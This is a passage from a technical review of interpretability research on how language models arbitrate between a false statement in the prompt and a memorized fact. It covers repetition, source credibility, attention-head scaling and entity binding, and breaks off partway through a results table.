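Pythia-2.8B followed the false statement more often when it was further from the question. It gave the false city on 29% of prompts with no filler, on 40.7% when about 128 tokens of prose on plant cells came before the statement, and on 92.5% when the prose came between the statement and the question. Fouilhé and colleagues note that this is hard to reconcile with a simple account based on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the prompt. Under that account, the model should copy more when the statement comes directly before the question.

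The prose may weaken recall instead of strengthening copying. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six models stopped giving the answer from memory in over 60% of cases after a passage was added to the prompt, even if it was irrelevant. But here the same amount of prose had far less effect when it came before the false statement, so any weakening of recall would have to depend on the prose being next to the question. The experimenter could test this by removing the false statement from each version and measuring how strongly the model still prefers Warsaw to London.

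The effect doesn't carry over to other models. Putting prose between the statement and the question raised the share of false cities by 16 percentage points in Qwen3-Base-4B, but lowered it by 28 points in Qwen3-4B, the same model after further training, and by 39 points in Ministral-3 Base 3B.

The content of the filler also matters. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the prose with true statements about other capitals, Pythia-2.8B's share of false cities fell from 93% to 41%. These statements have the same form as the false one, so they probably compete with it for attention in the same heads, as in the softmax example above. In Pythia-1.4B, with 512 tokens of such statements, the false one won on 30% of prompts when it came first and 8% when it sat in the middle. A position curve measured with one filler may therefore be a poor predictor of the curve with another.

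### How well the model knows the fact

Fouilhé and colleagues varied the strength of the memory by sorting the countries into ten groups according to how often their names appear in ordinary text. In Pythia-2.8B, the share of memorized answers rose from 18% for the rarest group to 80% for the most common. By their criterion, 17 of the 31 models showed a clear upward trend.

The trend was absent in some of the largest models, but Qwen3-14B is only weak evidence against it. That model gave the memorized capital on at most 2.4% of prompts in any group, which left almost no room for a trend to appear. Qwen3-Base-14B is a better counterexample, because its share stayed between 21 and 32% with no upward trend. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models with far more training data may have learned even the rare countries well, or that the word counts may not accurately reflect these models' training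 data.

*Three Regimes* tested five chat models on 450 questions, grouped by the Wikipedia page views of their subjects. In one condition the model saw a false sentence and then the question. In the other it first answered from memory, then saw the false sentence and the question again. The table gives the percentage of questions in the least and most popular thirds on which the model adopted the false answer.

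| Model | Sentence only, obscure | Sentence only, famous | After answering, obscure | After answering, famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* concludes that popularity is the main predictor only once the model has committed to an answer. The percentages fit that conclusion, but most of the "sentence only" figures are too close to 100% to show an effect. For GPT-5.5, the two groups' figures correspond to 149 and 148 answers out of 150, and that one-answer difference halves the odds.

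Llama is the only model far enough from the ceiling for a useful comparison. Going from obscure to famous facts lowered its log-odds of adopting the false answer by 1.9 in the first condition and by 1.5 in the second. Popularity therefore had a similar effect in both, as additive voting predicts if the earlier answer counts as one more vote against the false one. The paper treats Llama as an exception and attributes its resistance partly to the implausibility of some false answers, such as an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

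The second condition doesn't isolate memory either, because the model's earlier answer is part of the prompt and the model can copy it. That answer was often wrong, since the models got only 40 to 62% of the questions right without help. The main regression doesn't control for whether the answer was right. A slope from this condition may therefore combine the strength of the memory with the model's tendency to stick to what it has just written.

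### The wording of the question

Changing words that favour neither city shifted the answers most. After the same false statement, Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital on 0% of prompts in the question-and-answer format, 71% when completing "The capital of Poland is", and 95% when the sentence began with "Of course". The gap between the best and worst of five wordings was 7 to 16 percentage points in the four GPT-2 models. In Pythia, it grew from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest.

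A wording could add a constant to D or change the weight of one of the cues. Measuring D with and without the false statement, under each wording, would separate the two possibilities. If wordings only add constants, the false statement will move D by the same amount under every wording. The wording "Poland's capital is" pushed Pythia models strongly towards memory without filler, but had the opposite effect with 128 tokens of prose. If that reversal holds relative to the other wordings, a constant for each wording can't explain it.

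The wording also affects what the other experiments can detect. Qwen3-14B showed no effect of country frequency in the question-and-answer format, where it almost never used its memory. It used its memory 71% of the time with the unfinished sentence, so repeating the frequency test with that wording could detect an effect.

Explicit instructions have a similar effect. When *Three Regimes* told models to use only the document, all five adopted nearly every false answer. When it told them to use their own knowledge, they adopted between 6 and 71% of the false answers. Popularity mattered again, with Llama adopting 56% of false answers about obscure facts and 27% about famous ones. The instruction may act like the gate in the combined model, turning one route down and the other up. But adding a large constant to D would also make models adopt nearly every false answer under the first instruction,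 so win rates alone can't distinguish a gate from a bias.

### When two sources in the prompt disagree

Many AI systems look up documents and add them to the prompt, and those documents may contradict each other. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used invented facts so that models could not answer from memory. They gave 13 models two tables that disagreed on one detail about a fictional person, building or other subject. They measured how far the probability of each answer moved when they named a source for each table, and averaged over both orders of the tables. Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

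Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a social media table with extra support. They printed the social media table twice, named two users as its source, or did both. The table below gives the average size of the resulting shift in preference, in percentage points.

| | One user | Two users |
|---|---|---|
| One social media table | 0 (starting point) | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables | 30.0 | 33.9 |

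A second copy of the table had about five times the effect of a second user. It made all 13 models favour the social media answer, even when both copies came from the same user. Naming a second user added 6.2 points with one copy of the table and 3.9 with two, an interaction contrast of −2.3. On this scale, the effects of text and users are nearly additive. But the figures average the size of each model's change in probability, ignoring its direction, so the two effects could still interact in log-odds.

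This reversal would count against winner-take-all arbitration only if the two tables are separate weak cues that together beat a strong one. If repetition turns them into one stronger cue, that cue can become stronger than the government's, and winner-take-all arbitration would produce the same reversal.

The effects of repetition and credibility are at least partly separable. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition weakened its effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. Schuster and colleagues had more success by training Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities with and without a repeated table, and prompting it to consider credibility. The shift caused by repeating the social media table fell from 33 points to 7, while the preference for the government source rose from 3 points to 9.

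Exact copies are an extreme case, since real documents usually repeat a claim in different words. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected web documents on 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions and gave four models up to ten documents that opposed their initial answer. These were either different documents or paraphrases of a single one. Paraphrases changed the answer more often in all four models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, they did so on 76% of questions, compared with 64% for different documents. Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer more often in response to different documents when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more effective than different documents as the number grew.

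The comparison may favour paraphrases. The questions had fewer than five documents per side on average, so many probably ran out of different documents well before ten, while a language model could always write another paraphrase. Quality is another problem, because most of the web documents were rated "weak" and a set of different documents will usually mix better and worse ones.

Naphade also started some prompts with one document supporting each answer. Further documents then changed the model's answer less often, and it took more of them to do so. Additive voting would not predict this if the first two documents had equal and opposite effects. Competition for attention could explain it, because each new document shares the model's attention with two others. The supporting document may also have been stronger than the opposing one. Paraphrases lost influence faster than different documents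 did, though only Llama-3.1-70B showed this consistently.

Document order had a smaller effect. With one document supporting its initial answer and one contradicting it, Llama-3.1-70B kept that answer 3.5% more often when the supporting document came first. Swapping two documents isolates the effect of position better than adding filler does, because the prompt's length and content stay the same.

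### Do repeats add votes?

Suppose the claim in the earlier example of a single copying head appears n times. Together, the copies receive n/(n + 1) of the head's attention, and full attention would add 6 logits to D. Suppose also that memory subtracts a fixed amount from D through a separate route.

| Copies | Contribution of the claim | D if memory subtracts 5 | D if memory subtracts 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
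| 1 | 3.0 | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 4.8 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| 8 | 5.3 | +0.3 | −1.7 |
| No limit | 6.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

The copies don't all contribute equally, because they share one attention head whose total attention is limited. The contributions of copying and memory still add together, so a repetition curve that levels off is compatible with additive pathways. In this example, enough repetition overrides the weaker memory but never the stronger one.

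*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo et al., 2026) proves a general version of this result. As the number of copies grows, the logit difference between two answers approaches a finite limit, whose sign determines whether repetition can ever change the answer. The proof starts with the first layer, where each head's output is a weighted average over the prompt. Once identical copies fill most of the prompt, adding more hardly changes that average. Position encoding makes each copy's score depend on its distance from the answer, but those variations also average out. The later copies therefore give the next layer nearly identical inputs, and the same argument applies there.

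The theorem assumes an unlimited context window and activations that stay within fixed bounds. The bounds on activations already prevent D from growing forever. The proof also shows that D settles at one value instead of continuing to fluctuate.

Hu and colleagues tested six models with up to 1,000 copies, estimating the limit for each question and using its sign to predict whether the answer would change. The predictions were right in 80 to 86% of cases on average, depending on whether the original and repeated answers were correct. But some of these scores give little evidence about answers that never change. When Falcon3-3B's original and repeated answers were both wrong, accuracy was 71.8% and the F1 score was 83.5%. If the F1 score counts a change as the positive case, it ignores correct predictions of "no change", and the two figures imply that such predictions made up less than 1%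 of cases.

In another experiment, extra copies made a claim less effective, which is a larger departure from a simple count than levelling off. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions, showed them lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. The lines either repeated "The answer is B" or attributed the answer to a different named person each time. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned a correct answer.

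The "simple count" columns show what would happen if every line added the same amount to the log-odds. They start from the 11.3% of correct answers that the models abandoned after six neutral reminders, and the amount added per line comes from the first row.

| Lines | Repeated line | Simple count | Different speakers | Simple count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 91.6% | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 83.0% | 99.9% | 67.2% | 90% |
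| 3 | 81.4% | 100% | 68.6% | 99% |
| 6 | 74.7% | 100% | 62.7% | 100% |

The gap in the first row must come from the wording, such as the name or the introduction to the speakers, because neither prompt repeats anything yet. The shapes of the two curves are more informative. Statements from different speakers gained influence up to three lines, though far less than counting them would predict, and lost influence at six. The repeated line lost influence at every step.

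No sum of positive votes can fall as the number of votes grows, even if each vote is worth less than the one before. Competition within a single head doesn't explain the fall either, since the total share of attention in the previous example rises with every copy. Something in the longer prompt must work against the claim. Hu and Qu suggest that many identical lines start to look like a disturbance rather than an answer, and they don't treat the results as a clean dose curve. If repetition is itself a cue for keeping the original answer, additive voting can still hold:

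D = b + (effect of the claim) − (effect of memory) − (penalty for repetition)

The penalty for repetition would have to grow faster than the effect of the claim. Alternatively, repetition might reduce the weight of the claim, which would be an interaction. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could repeat an irrelevant line the same number of times alongside a single copy of the claim. The penalty would still appear if it applied to repetition in general, but not if it were specific to the repeated claim.

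The fall also contrasts with the result for Pythia, where a second copy greatly strengthened the claim. The Pythia models were trained only to continue text, whereas Hu and Qu tested models also trained to follow instructions. In Hu and Qu's experiment, a single line already won 92% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

The results of Hu and Qu's test with three correct and three wrong lines are also hard to explain by a simple count. Six models abandoned an average of 44% of their correct answers, compared with 10% when Hu and Qu only asked them to check their answer. If the models were counting, the two sides would cancel and they would abandon few correct answers. Gemma-2-9B abandoned 58% after the mixed lines and 42% after six wrong ones, so replacing three wrong lines with correct ones made it less accurate. These averages come from a single ordering of the lines, so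 position could explain part of the result.

Removing one of two copies before the softmax, and in a separate run after it, could show whether the copies share a route. In the one-head example, the remaining copy would contribute 3 logits if the other were removed before the softmax and 2 if it were removed after. If the copies contributed independently, the remaining copy would contribute the same amount in both runs.

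## Scaling the attention heads behind each answer

Changing the prompt shows how far a false statement shifts D, but not which part of the network carries the shift. To find that out, an experimenter can grade a signal inside the model by multiplying the output of one attention head by a number α. Setting α to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the head's output, 2 doubles it and −1 reverses it. If no later layer responds to the change, D moves in a straight line:

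D(α) = D(1) + (α − 1)·d

Here d is the head's contribution in logits. If the head carries the influence of the false statement, scaling the head should also scale the statement's weight. (Experimenters can grade a steering vector, a direction added to the activations, in the same way, but it need not correspond to any particular head.)

A narrower method multiplies only the head's attention to one position. In the earlier example of a single copying head, the A statement received 0.20 of the attention and contributed 1.2 logits. Doubling that share after the softmax would raise the contribution to 2.4 logits and leave the B statement's contribution unchanged. But the shares would then sum to 1.2 instead of 1, so a large multiplier puts the model in a state it never reaches in normal use.

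### Finding the heads and scaling them

Yu and colleagues and Ortu and colleagues both used direct logit attribution to look for heads. Each head adds a vector to the residual stream, and the model computes a token's logit by taking the dot product of the final stream with a vector for that token. To find a head's contribution to D, the experimenter subtracts Warsaw's vector from London's and takes the dot product of the result with the head's output. The model also rescales the final stream according to its size. If the experimenter holds that scale fixed, the contributions of all the components sum exactly to D.

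Yu and colleagues calculated these contributions for the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B, using 200 capital-city prompts. The model had answered half of these from memory and half by copying. They chose a "memory head" and an "in-context head" from the strongest candidates and multiplied each head's value vectors, which hold the content it moves between positions, by a factor α. They plotted results across a range of α on the 200 prompts, then tested single values on all 62,992 prompts.

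The largest change came from giving the memory head a negative multiplier (the paper gives it as −0.7 in one place and −1.5 in another). The share of answers naming the prompt's city rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share naming the memorized city fell from 43% to 4%. Pushing the model towards memory was harder, as a larger positive multiplier on the same head raised memorized answers only to 50%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) likewise concludes that copying is easier to induce than recall.

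The intervention did more than switch answers from one city to the other. The share of answers naming neither city fell from 31% to about 10%. The number of answers beginning "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those gave the prompt's city. The head may therefore have affected the form of the answer, which then made copying easier. Fouilhé and colleagues found that wording alone can shift the answers a great deal, so comparing the logits of the two cities at a fixed position would be safer.

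Ortu and colleagues studied GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 prompts for each. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In GPT-2, two heads, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10, made about 70% of the total contribution against the copied word, "Google". Both attended to "Google" and favoured the correct answer, "Apple", by lowering Google's logit rather than raising Apple's.

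They then multiplied the attention from the last token to the copied word in those two heads of GPT-2 and in three heads of Pythia. They tried multipliers of 2, 5, 10 and 100 but reported only the best, 5 for both models. The share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50% in GPT-2 and from 30% to 50% in Pythia.

### What the reproductions found

Two groups repeated this work in 2025, and both confirmed that scaling these heads changes the answers in GPT-2 and Pythia. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, also published the curve for GPT-2:

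| Multiplier α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 0.7% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 50.3% | 52.7% | 0.7% |

Scaling randomly chosen heads in the same layers left the model copying at multipliers up to 10, so the rise depends on these particular heads. The collapse at 100 is harder to interpret, because the model mostly gave words that were neither the fact nor the copied answer. Apple's lead over Google could still have been growing while a third word scored higher than both, and a curve of D would show whether it was.

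Campregher and colleagues also tested whether the heads suppress only false statements. They put the true answer in the first sentence and scaled the same heads. GPT-2's share of factual answers fell below 90% at a multiplier of 5 and below 70% at 10. The heads therefore suppress copying in general, even when the copied word is correct.

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that when the false statement was removed, GPT-2's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, although Ortu and colleagues had described the data as filtered for correct recall. The effect remained after proper filtering, with factual answers rising from 5% to 46%.

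The other problem is that many subjects contain the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". Campregher and colleagues found this in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts. At a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 gave the factual answer on 71% of those prompts but only 23% of the rest. Much of GPT-2's apparent recall may have been copying from the subject's name.

The method worked less well on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favoured copying, while support for the fact was spread over many heads. Removing the copying head, or multiplying the two strongest fact-supporting heads by 5, raised the factual share only from 15% to 22%.

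They also varied the opening word of the prompt in GPT-2 and, in a separate test, replaced the unfinished sentence with a question. The percentages below count only answers that gave the fact or the copied word. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Start of prompt | Factual, α = 1 | Factual, α = 5 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% | +3.1 |
| "Fact Check" | 3.4% | 32.1% | +2.6 |
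| "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.1% | +2.8 |
| "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% | +2.7 |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% | +2.8 |

Dotsinski and colleagues concluded that the effect of scaling depends largely on the opening word. This holds in percentages, where the gap between "Review" and "Validate" grows from 4 points to 19. In log-odds, the gap shrinks from 1.2 to 0.8 and scaling has a similar effect in every row, so the effects of wording and scaling are nearly additive. These log-odds are computed from counts, however, and the average of D could behave differently.

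The question-format counts also show why the third answer matters. Scaling reduced copied answers from 2,171 to 175, but factual answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751, leaving about 1,400 prompts that produced neither. These results are consistent with the heads suppressing copying without strengthening recall.

### Contributions that sum to D can still interact

Direct logit attribution breaks D into a sum, but that alone doesn't show that a model's routes add. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes an "additive motif" with three conditions: several components each raise the correct answer's logit independently, their effects on the other possible answers differ, and together they favour the correct answer even if no single component would put it first.

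They give the example of a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 logit to "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is +0.5 for 6 but −0.5 for 4, so neither part is enough on its own.

Chughtai and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-2.8B with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads mainly used the subject and promoted facts about the Colosseum, including Italy and Rome. Others mainly used the relation and promoted many countries. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so the researchers could also split one head's contribution between the subject and the relation.

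Replacing the activations of the main relation heads with activations from other prompts did not reduce performance on average, which suggests that these heads don't depend on the subject. But the subject and the relation both favour Italy, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when two cues favour different answers.

A sum at the output is compatible with any interaction that happens earlier. Suppose that memory of Warsaw weakens the copying heads before they write their output:

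| Contribution to D | Statement only | Memory only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying heads | +4 | 0 | +1 |
| Memory heads | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| D | +4 | −3 | −2 |

The contributions sum to D in every column, but additive voting predicts +1 for the prompt with both cues, not −2. Winner-take-all arbitration would also pass the attribution test. If the memory were stronger and completely suppressed the copying heads, the memory would contribute −3 and the copying heads 0, which still sum to a D of −3. Additive voting also requires each contribution to stay the same when the other cue changes, and the experimenter has to measure this separately.

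One of the heads that Ortu and colleagues scaled, L10H7, responds to other routes in this way. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that L10H7 acts when earlier layers already favour a word that appears in the prompt. The head attends to that word and lowers its logit, a mechanism that accounted for 76.9% of its effect on ordinary text. Its output therefore depends on how strongly earlier layers promote copying, even though it looks like a memory head on conflict prompts because it opposes the copied answer. Scaling it should change the weight of the false statement more than the weight of the memory.

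*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a later head that seems to amplify whichever answer the residual stream already favours. Such a head would move a model towards winner-take-all arbitration, even though its output is added to the final sum like any other.

### Heads that change roles

A head's role can also depend on the kind of conflict. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared a single false sentence with a coherent false paragraph in Gemma-2b. They took the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the prompt's answer when the conflict was a single sentence. When the conflict was a paragraph, removing two of these heads lowered that probability. For one of them, the change went from +0.13 to −0.17.

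Removing several heads together also gave unexpected results. Li and colleagues chose heads whose individual removal made the memorized answer more likely. In the paragraph condition, the probability of that answer was 0.03 in the unmodified model, 0.12 without the top head, 0.24 without the top three and 0.14 without the top ten. If each removal raised the probability by a fixed amount on some scale, removing ten heads would have to give the highest probability.

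Their explanation uses a simplified model with one head in each of two layers. The layer 1 head supplies information that the layer 2 head needs for copying, but the layer 2 head can also recall facts. Removing the layer 1 head stops the copying and lets the layer 2 head recall facts instead. Removing both heads stops the recall too. Someone who measured the layer 2 head in the unmodified model would classify it as a copying head and miss this change.

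Li and colleagues reduced the problem by running the model twice. They saved the chosen heads' outputs from an unmodified run, then added scaled copies of them in a second run, so the amount added didn't depend on how earlier interventions changed each head. On paragraph conflicts, Gemma's average accuracy over six kinds of fact was 0.2% without intervention, 52.7% with the single-run version and 73.4% with the two-run version.

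### When later components compensate

As Heimersheim and Nanda warned, removing a head can understate its importance. *Successor Heads* (2023) distinguishes a head's direct effect, which comes from what it writes to the final stream, from its total effect, which includes every later response. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures compensation as the difference between the two:

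self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If removing a head takes away 4 logits directly but D falls by only 1, later components have supplied the other 3. The paper finds this repair in several models, but it is incomplete and noisy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) likewise found that compensation greatly reduced the total effect of removing attention layers.

Copy suppression explains some of this compensation. McDougall and colleagues studied GPT-2 on sentences that end with one of two people's names. When they disabled the three main heads that copy the right name, the copy-suppression heads L10H7 and L11H10 had less to suppress. These two heads accounted for 39% of the compensation.

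Other heads, called backup heads, contribute little until the main heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2's heads by the effect of removing each one alone. A known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When heads were ranked by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed, the figure was 94%.

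Grading can distinguish these two kinds of compensation. In the invented example below, a head contributes 4α logits directly. A counterweight always subtracts three-quarters of that amount, while a backup adds nothing until α falls below 0.5 and then adds 6·(0.5 − α). The entries show how far D moves from the unmodified run.

| Multiplier α | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
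| With the counterweight | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 |
| With the backup | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 | −1 |

Removing the head (α = 0) causes a drop of 1 logit in both cases. Halving it causes a drop of 0.5 with the counterweight and 2 with the backup. The straight line in the counterweight case means that the counterweight was already acting in the unmodified model, so the head's net influence is 1 logit. With the backup, the single measurement at α = 0 greatly understates what the head contributes in normal use.

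Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that later components mostly respond linearly to changes in an earlier signal. They gave four chat models true and false statements to judge, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They then varied the signal in those neurons from its normal value, through zero, to its value on the matching statement with the opposite truth value. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded to it reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three levels predicted the intermediate levels fairly well, explaining 65 to 91% of the variation depending on the model.

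This suggests that much of what looks like repair is a constant opposition that becomes visible when its target disappears. But the responses levelled off once the signal went beyond full reversal. In the models with two such neurons, making small changes to both at once also moved the later components more than the two separate effects combined. The straight lines therefore don't justify using multipliers of 5 or 10, or assuming that the effects of joint interventions add up.

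A weight estimated from prompts already includes the responses of all later components, so the experimenter should compare it with a head's total effect. Direct logit attribution leaves those responses out, so comparing the weight with it could make a response that counteracts the head look like a missing or misidentified pathway.

### Crossing the cue with the heads

The most direct test of whether a route carries a cue is to vary the cue and the heads together. Suppose that D rises by 2 logits per unit of the false statement's strength and falls by 1 per unit of the memory's strength, with no offset. The experimenter halves the output of the supposed copying heads. In this example, the heads could have any of three functions:

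- They carry only the statement, supplying 1.5 of its 2 logits per unit.
- They are shared, and also supply 0.6 of the memory's 1 logit per unit.
- They push towards the prompt's city by a constant 1.5 logits, whatever the cues, and something else cancels this push in the unmodified model.

| Statement, memory | Unmodified D | Statement only, halved | Shared, halved | Constant push, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
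| 1, 1 | +1 | +0.25 | +0.55 | +0.25 |
| 3, 1 | +5 | +2.75 | +3.05 | +4.25 |
| 1, 3 | −1 | −1.75 | −0.85 | −1.75 |
| 3, 3 | +3 | +0.75 | +1.65 | +2.25 |
| Slope for the statement | +2 | +1.25 | +1.25 | +2 |
| Slope for memory | −1 | −1 | −0.7 | −1 |

If the heads form a separate route for the statement, halving their output changes only the statement's slope. With a weak statement, though, the separate route and the constant push give identical results at both levels of memory, so an experimenter must vary the statement's strength as well as scale the heads to tell them apart. Repeating the test at several scaling factors α between 0.5 and 1.5 would show whether the slope changes steadily or a backup takes over.

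Under winner-take-all arbitration, scaling one cue's heads can change the other cue's slope even if the cues share no heads. Suppose the statement contributes 2 logits and the memory contributes either 1.5 or 2.5. D is +2 when the memory is weaker and −2.5 when it is stronger, which looks like a slope of −4.5 for memory. If scaling the statement's heads reduces its contribution to 1.25, memory wins both times, D is −1.5 or −2.5, and the slope becomes −1. The slope changed because scaling changed which cue wins when the memory is weaker, although the heads carry nothing from memory. The experimenter can rule out this explanation by also testing strengths at which the same cue wins before and after scaling.

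Yu and colleagues came close to this design when they sorted their results by how often each country appeared in the training data. Country frequency still had an effect when they increased the in-context head's output. A separate copying route would produce this result, though they regarded it as a partial failure of the intervention.

Reversing the memory head flattened the frequency curve, as if memory had lost its influence. However, memorized answers had fallen to 4%, and at that level a difference of 1 logit between rare and common countries would separate them by only about 4 percentage points. The comparison also used only two multipliers per head, one positive and one negative. Measuring D at several multipliers between 0 and 1 would show whether the slope for country frequency shrinks in proportion to the head's output.

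## Three ways of finding an entity in a list

In the capital-city experiments, the prompt contained the conflict. An interchange intervention can instead create a conflict inside the model, between signals that agree on ordinary prompts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used this approach to study how models answer questions such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?"

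To answer, a model has to keep track of which person goes with which food, which researchers call binding. The people and foods are entities, and each clause contains one group of them. Earlier studies of lists with two or three groups had concluded that models find the answer by its position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups, and found two more mechanisms at work. If the question is "What does Ann love?", the three mechanisms are:

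- Positional: the model notes that Ann is in the second group and retrieves the food from the second group.
- Lexical: the model keeps the name "Ann" and retrieves the food bound to that name.
- Reflexive: the model keeps a pointer to the word "pie" and follows it back to that word in the list.

Some questions require the reflexive mechanism, even though it looks roundabout. Attention only reaches earlier words, so the model can't store anything about pie at "Ann", which comes before "pie". If the question is "Who loves pie?", a search for an entity labelled "pie" would therefore miss Ann. But the model can store a pointer to Ann at the later word "pie" and retrieve it when "pie" appears in the question.

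### One intervention, three answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues illustrate the method with two lists of four pairs:

| | List 1 | List 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Group 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Group 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Group 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The right answers are tea for list 1 and pie for list 2, and all three mechanisms lead to them. The experimenter runs the model on list 2 and saves the residual stream at the last token, from a layer where it contains the information needed to find the answer but not the answer itself. The experimenter then inserts this saved state into the run on list 1, and the later layers use it to search list 1:

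| Mechanism | Information from list 2 | Answer from list 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Group 2 | Jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | Pointer to "pie" | Pie |

If the intervention has no effect, the model still answers "tea". Each mechanism leads to a different answer, so the model's answer shows which mechanism prevailed.

The experimenter controls where each signal points but not how strong it is, because the saved state carries over all three signals at the strengths they had in the other run. The graded variable is therefore position in the list, which affects signal strength only indirectly.

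### Twenty groups

In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost completely determined Gemma 2 2B's answers when it pointed to the first or last group, but accounted for only about 20% of them when it pointed to the middle. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three mechanisms but clustered near the position it indicated, which shows that the positional signal is still present in the middle of the list but is imprecise there.

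The model's activations show the same blurring. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a group's position from these activations. It easily identified the first and last groups but confused those in the middle, and it did worse on longer lists. To test whether the number of groups or the length of the text was the cause, they padded shorter lists to the length of the 20-group list. The padding changed the results only slightly, so the number of groups mattered more.

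In the middle of the list, the order of words within a group determined which mechanism took over. The model relied mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, and mostly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last. In groups of three entities with the answer in the middle, both mechanisms contributed.

### A pointer or the answer itself?

In the four-pair example, the reflexive mechanism predicts "pie", which is also the right answer for list 2, so the intervention might have just carried over the finished answer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in list 2 with "cod", a word that appears nowhere in list 1. The model would output "cod" if the saved state contained the finished answer, but not if it contained a pointer, because the pointer would match nothing in list 1.

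At the layer used in the main experiments, the model did not give the missing entity as its answer. The same replacement one layer later did produce that answer, which rules out the explanation that the model refuses to name entities missing from the list. The earlier layer holds a pointer to an entity rather than the entity itself.

They also blocked attention between particular words and found that the lexical and reflexive signals reach the end of the prompt by partly different routes. When the answer came first in its group, the pointer had to pass to the word in the question from the same word in the list. Blocking that connection in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came second, accuracy was still 90% even when the word in the question could not attend to any entity in the list. The lexical signal doesn't need that connection because the word in the question is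 itself the search term.

### The fitted formula

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula for the logit of the entity in each group. Let P, L and R be the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point. The logit for group i is

Y(i) = w_pos·N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex(L)·[i = L] + w_ref(R)·[i = R]

A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

The first term is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on group P, so the positional signal also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. Its width σ is a quadratic function of P's place in the list, and the fitted curve is widest when P is in the middle of the list. The area under the curve is fixed, so doubling σ halves the height of the peak, making the positional signal weaker as well as less precise.

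The second term raises only group L's score, by a weight that depends on where L is in the list. The third term does the same for group R. With 20 groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, w_pos, and three that set the width.

This is additive voting extended to 20 possible answers. Each signal's weight can depend on that signal's position, but not on where the other two point.

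To fit the formula, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of P, L and R, or 1.2 million in total. They converted the scores from each intervention into probabilities over the 20 groups, then averaged these to get one distribution per combination. They used 70% of the 8,000 distributions to fit the formula and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

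Their measure of fit is the Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 if two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B on sentences about musicians, with three entities per group:

| Version of the formula | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
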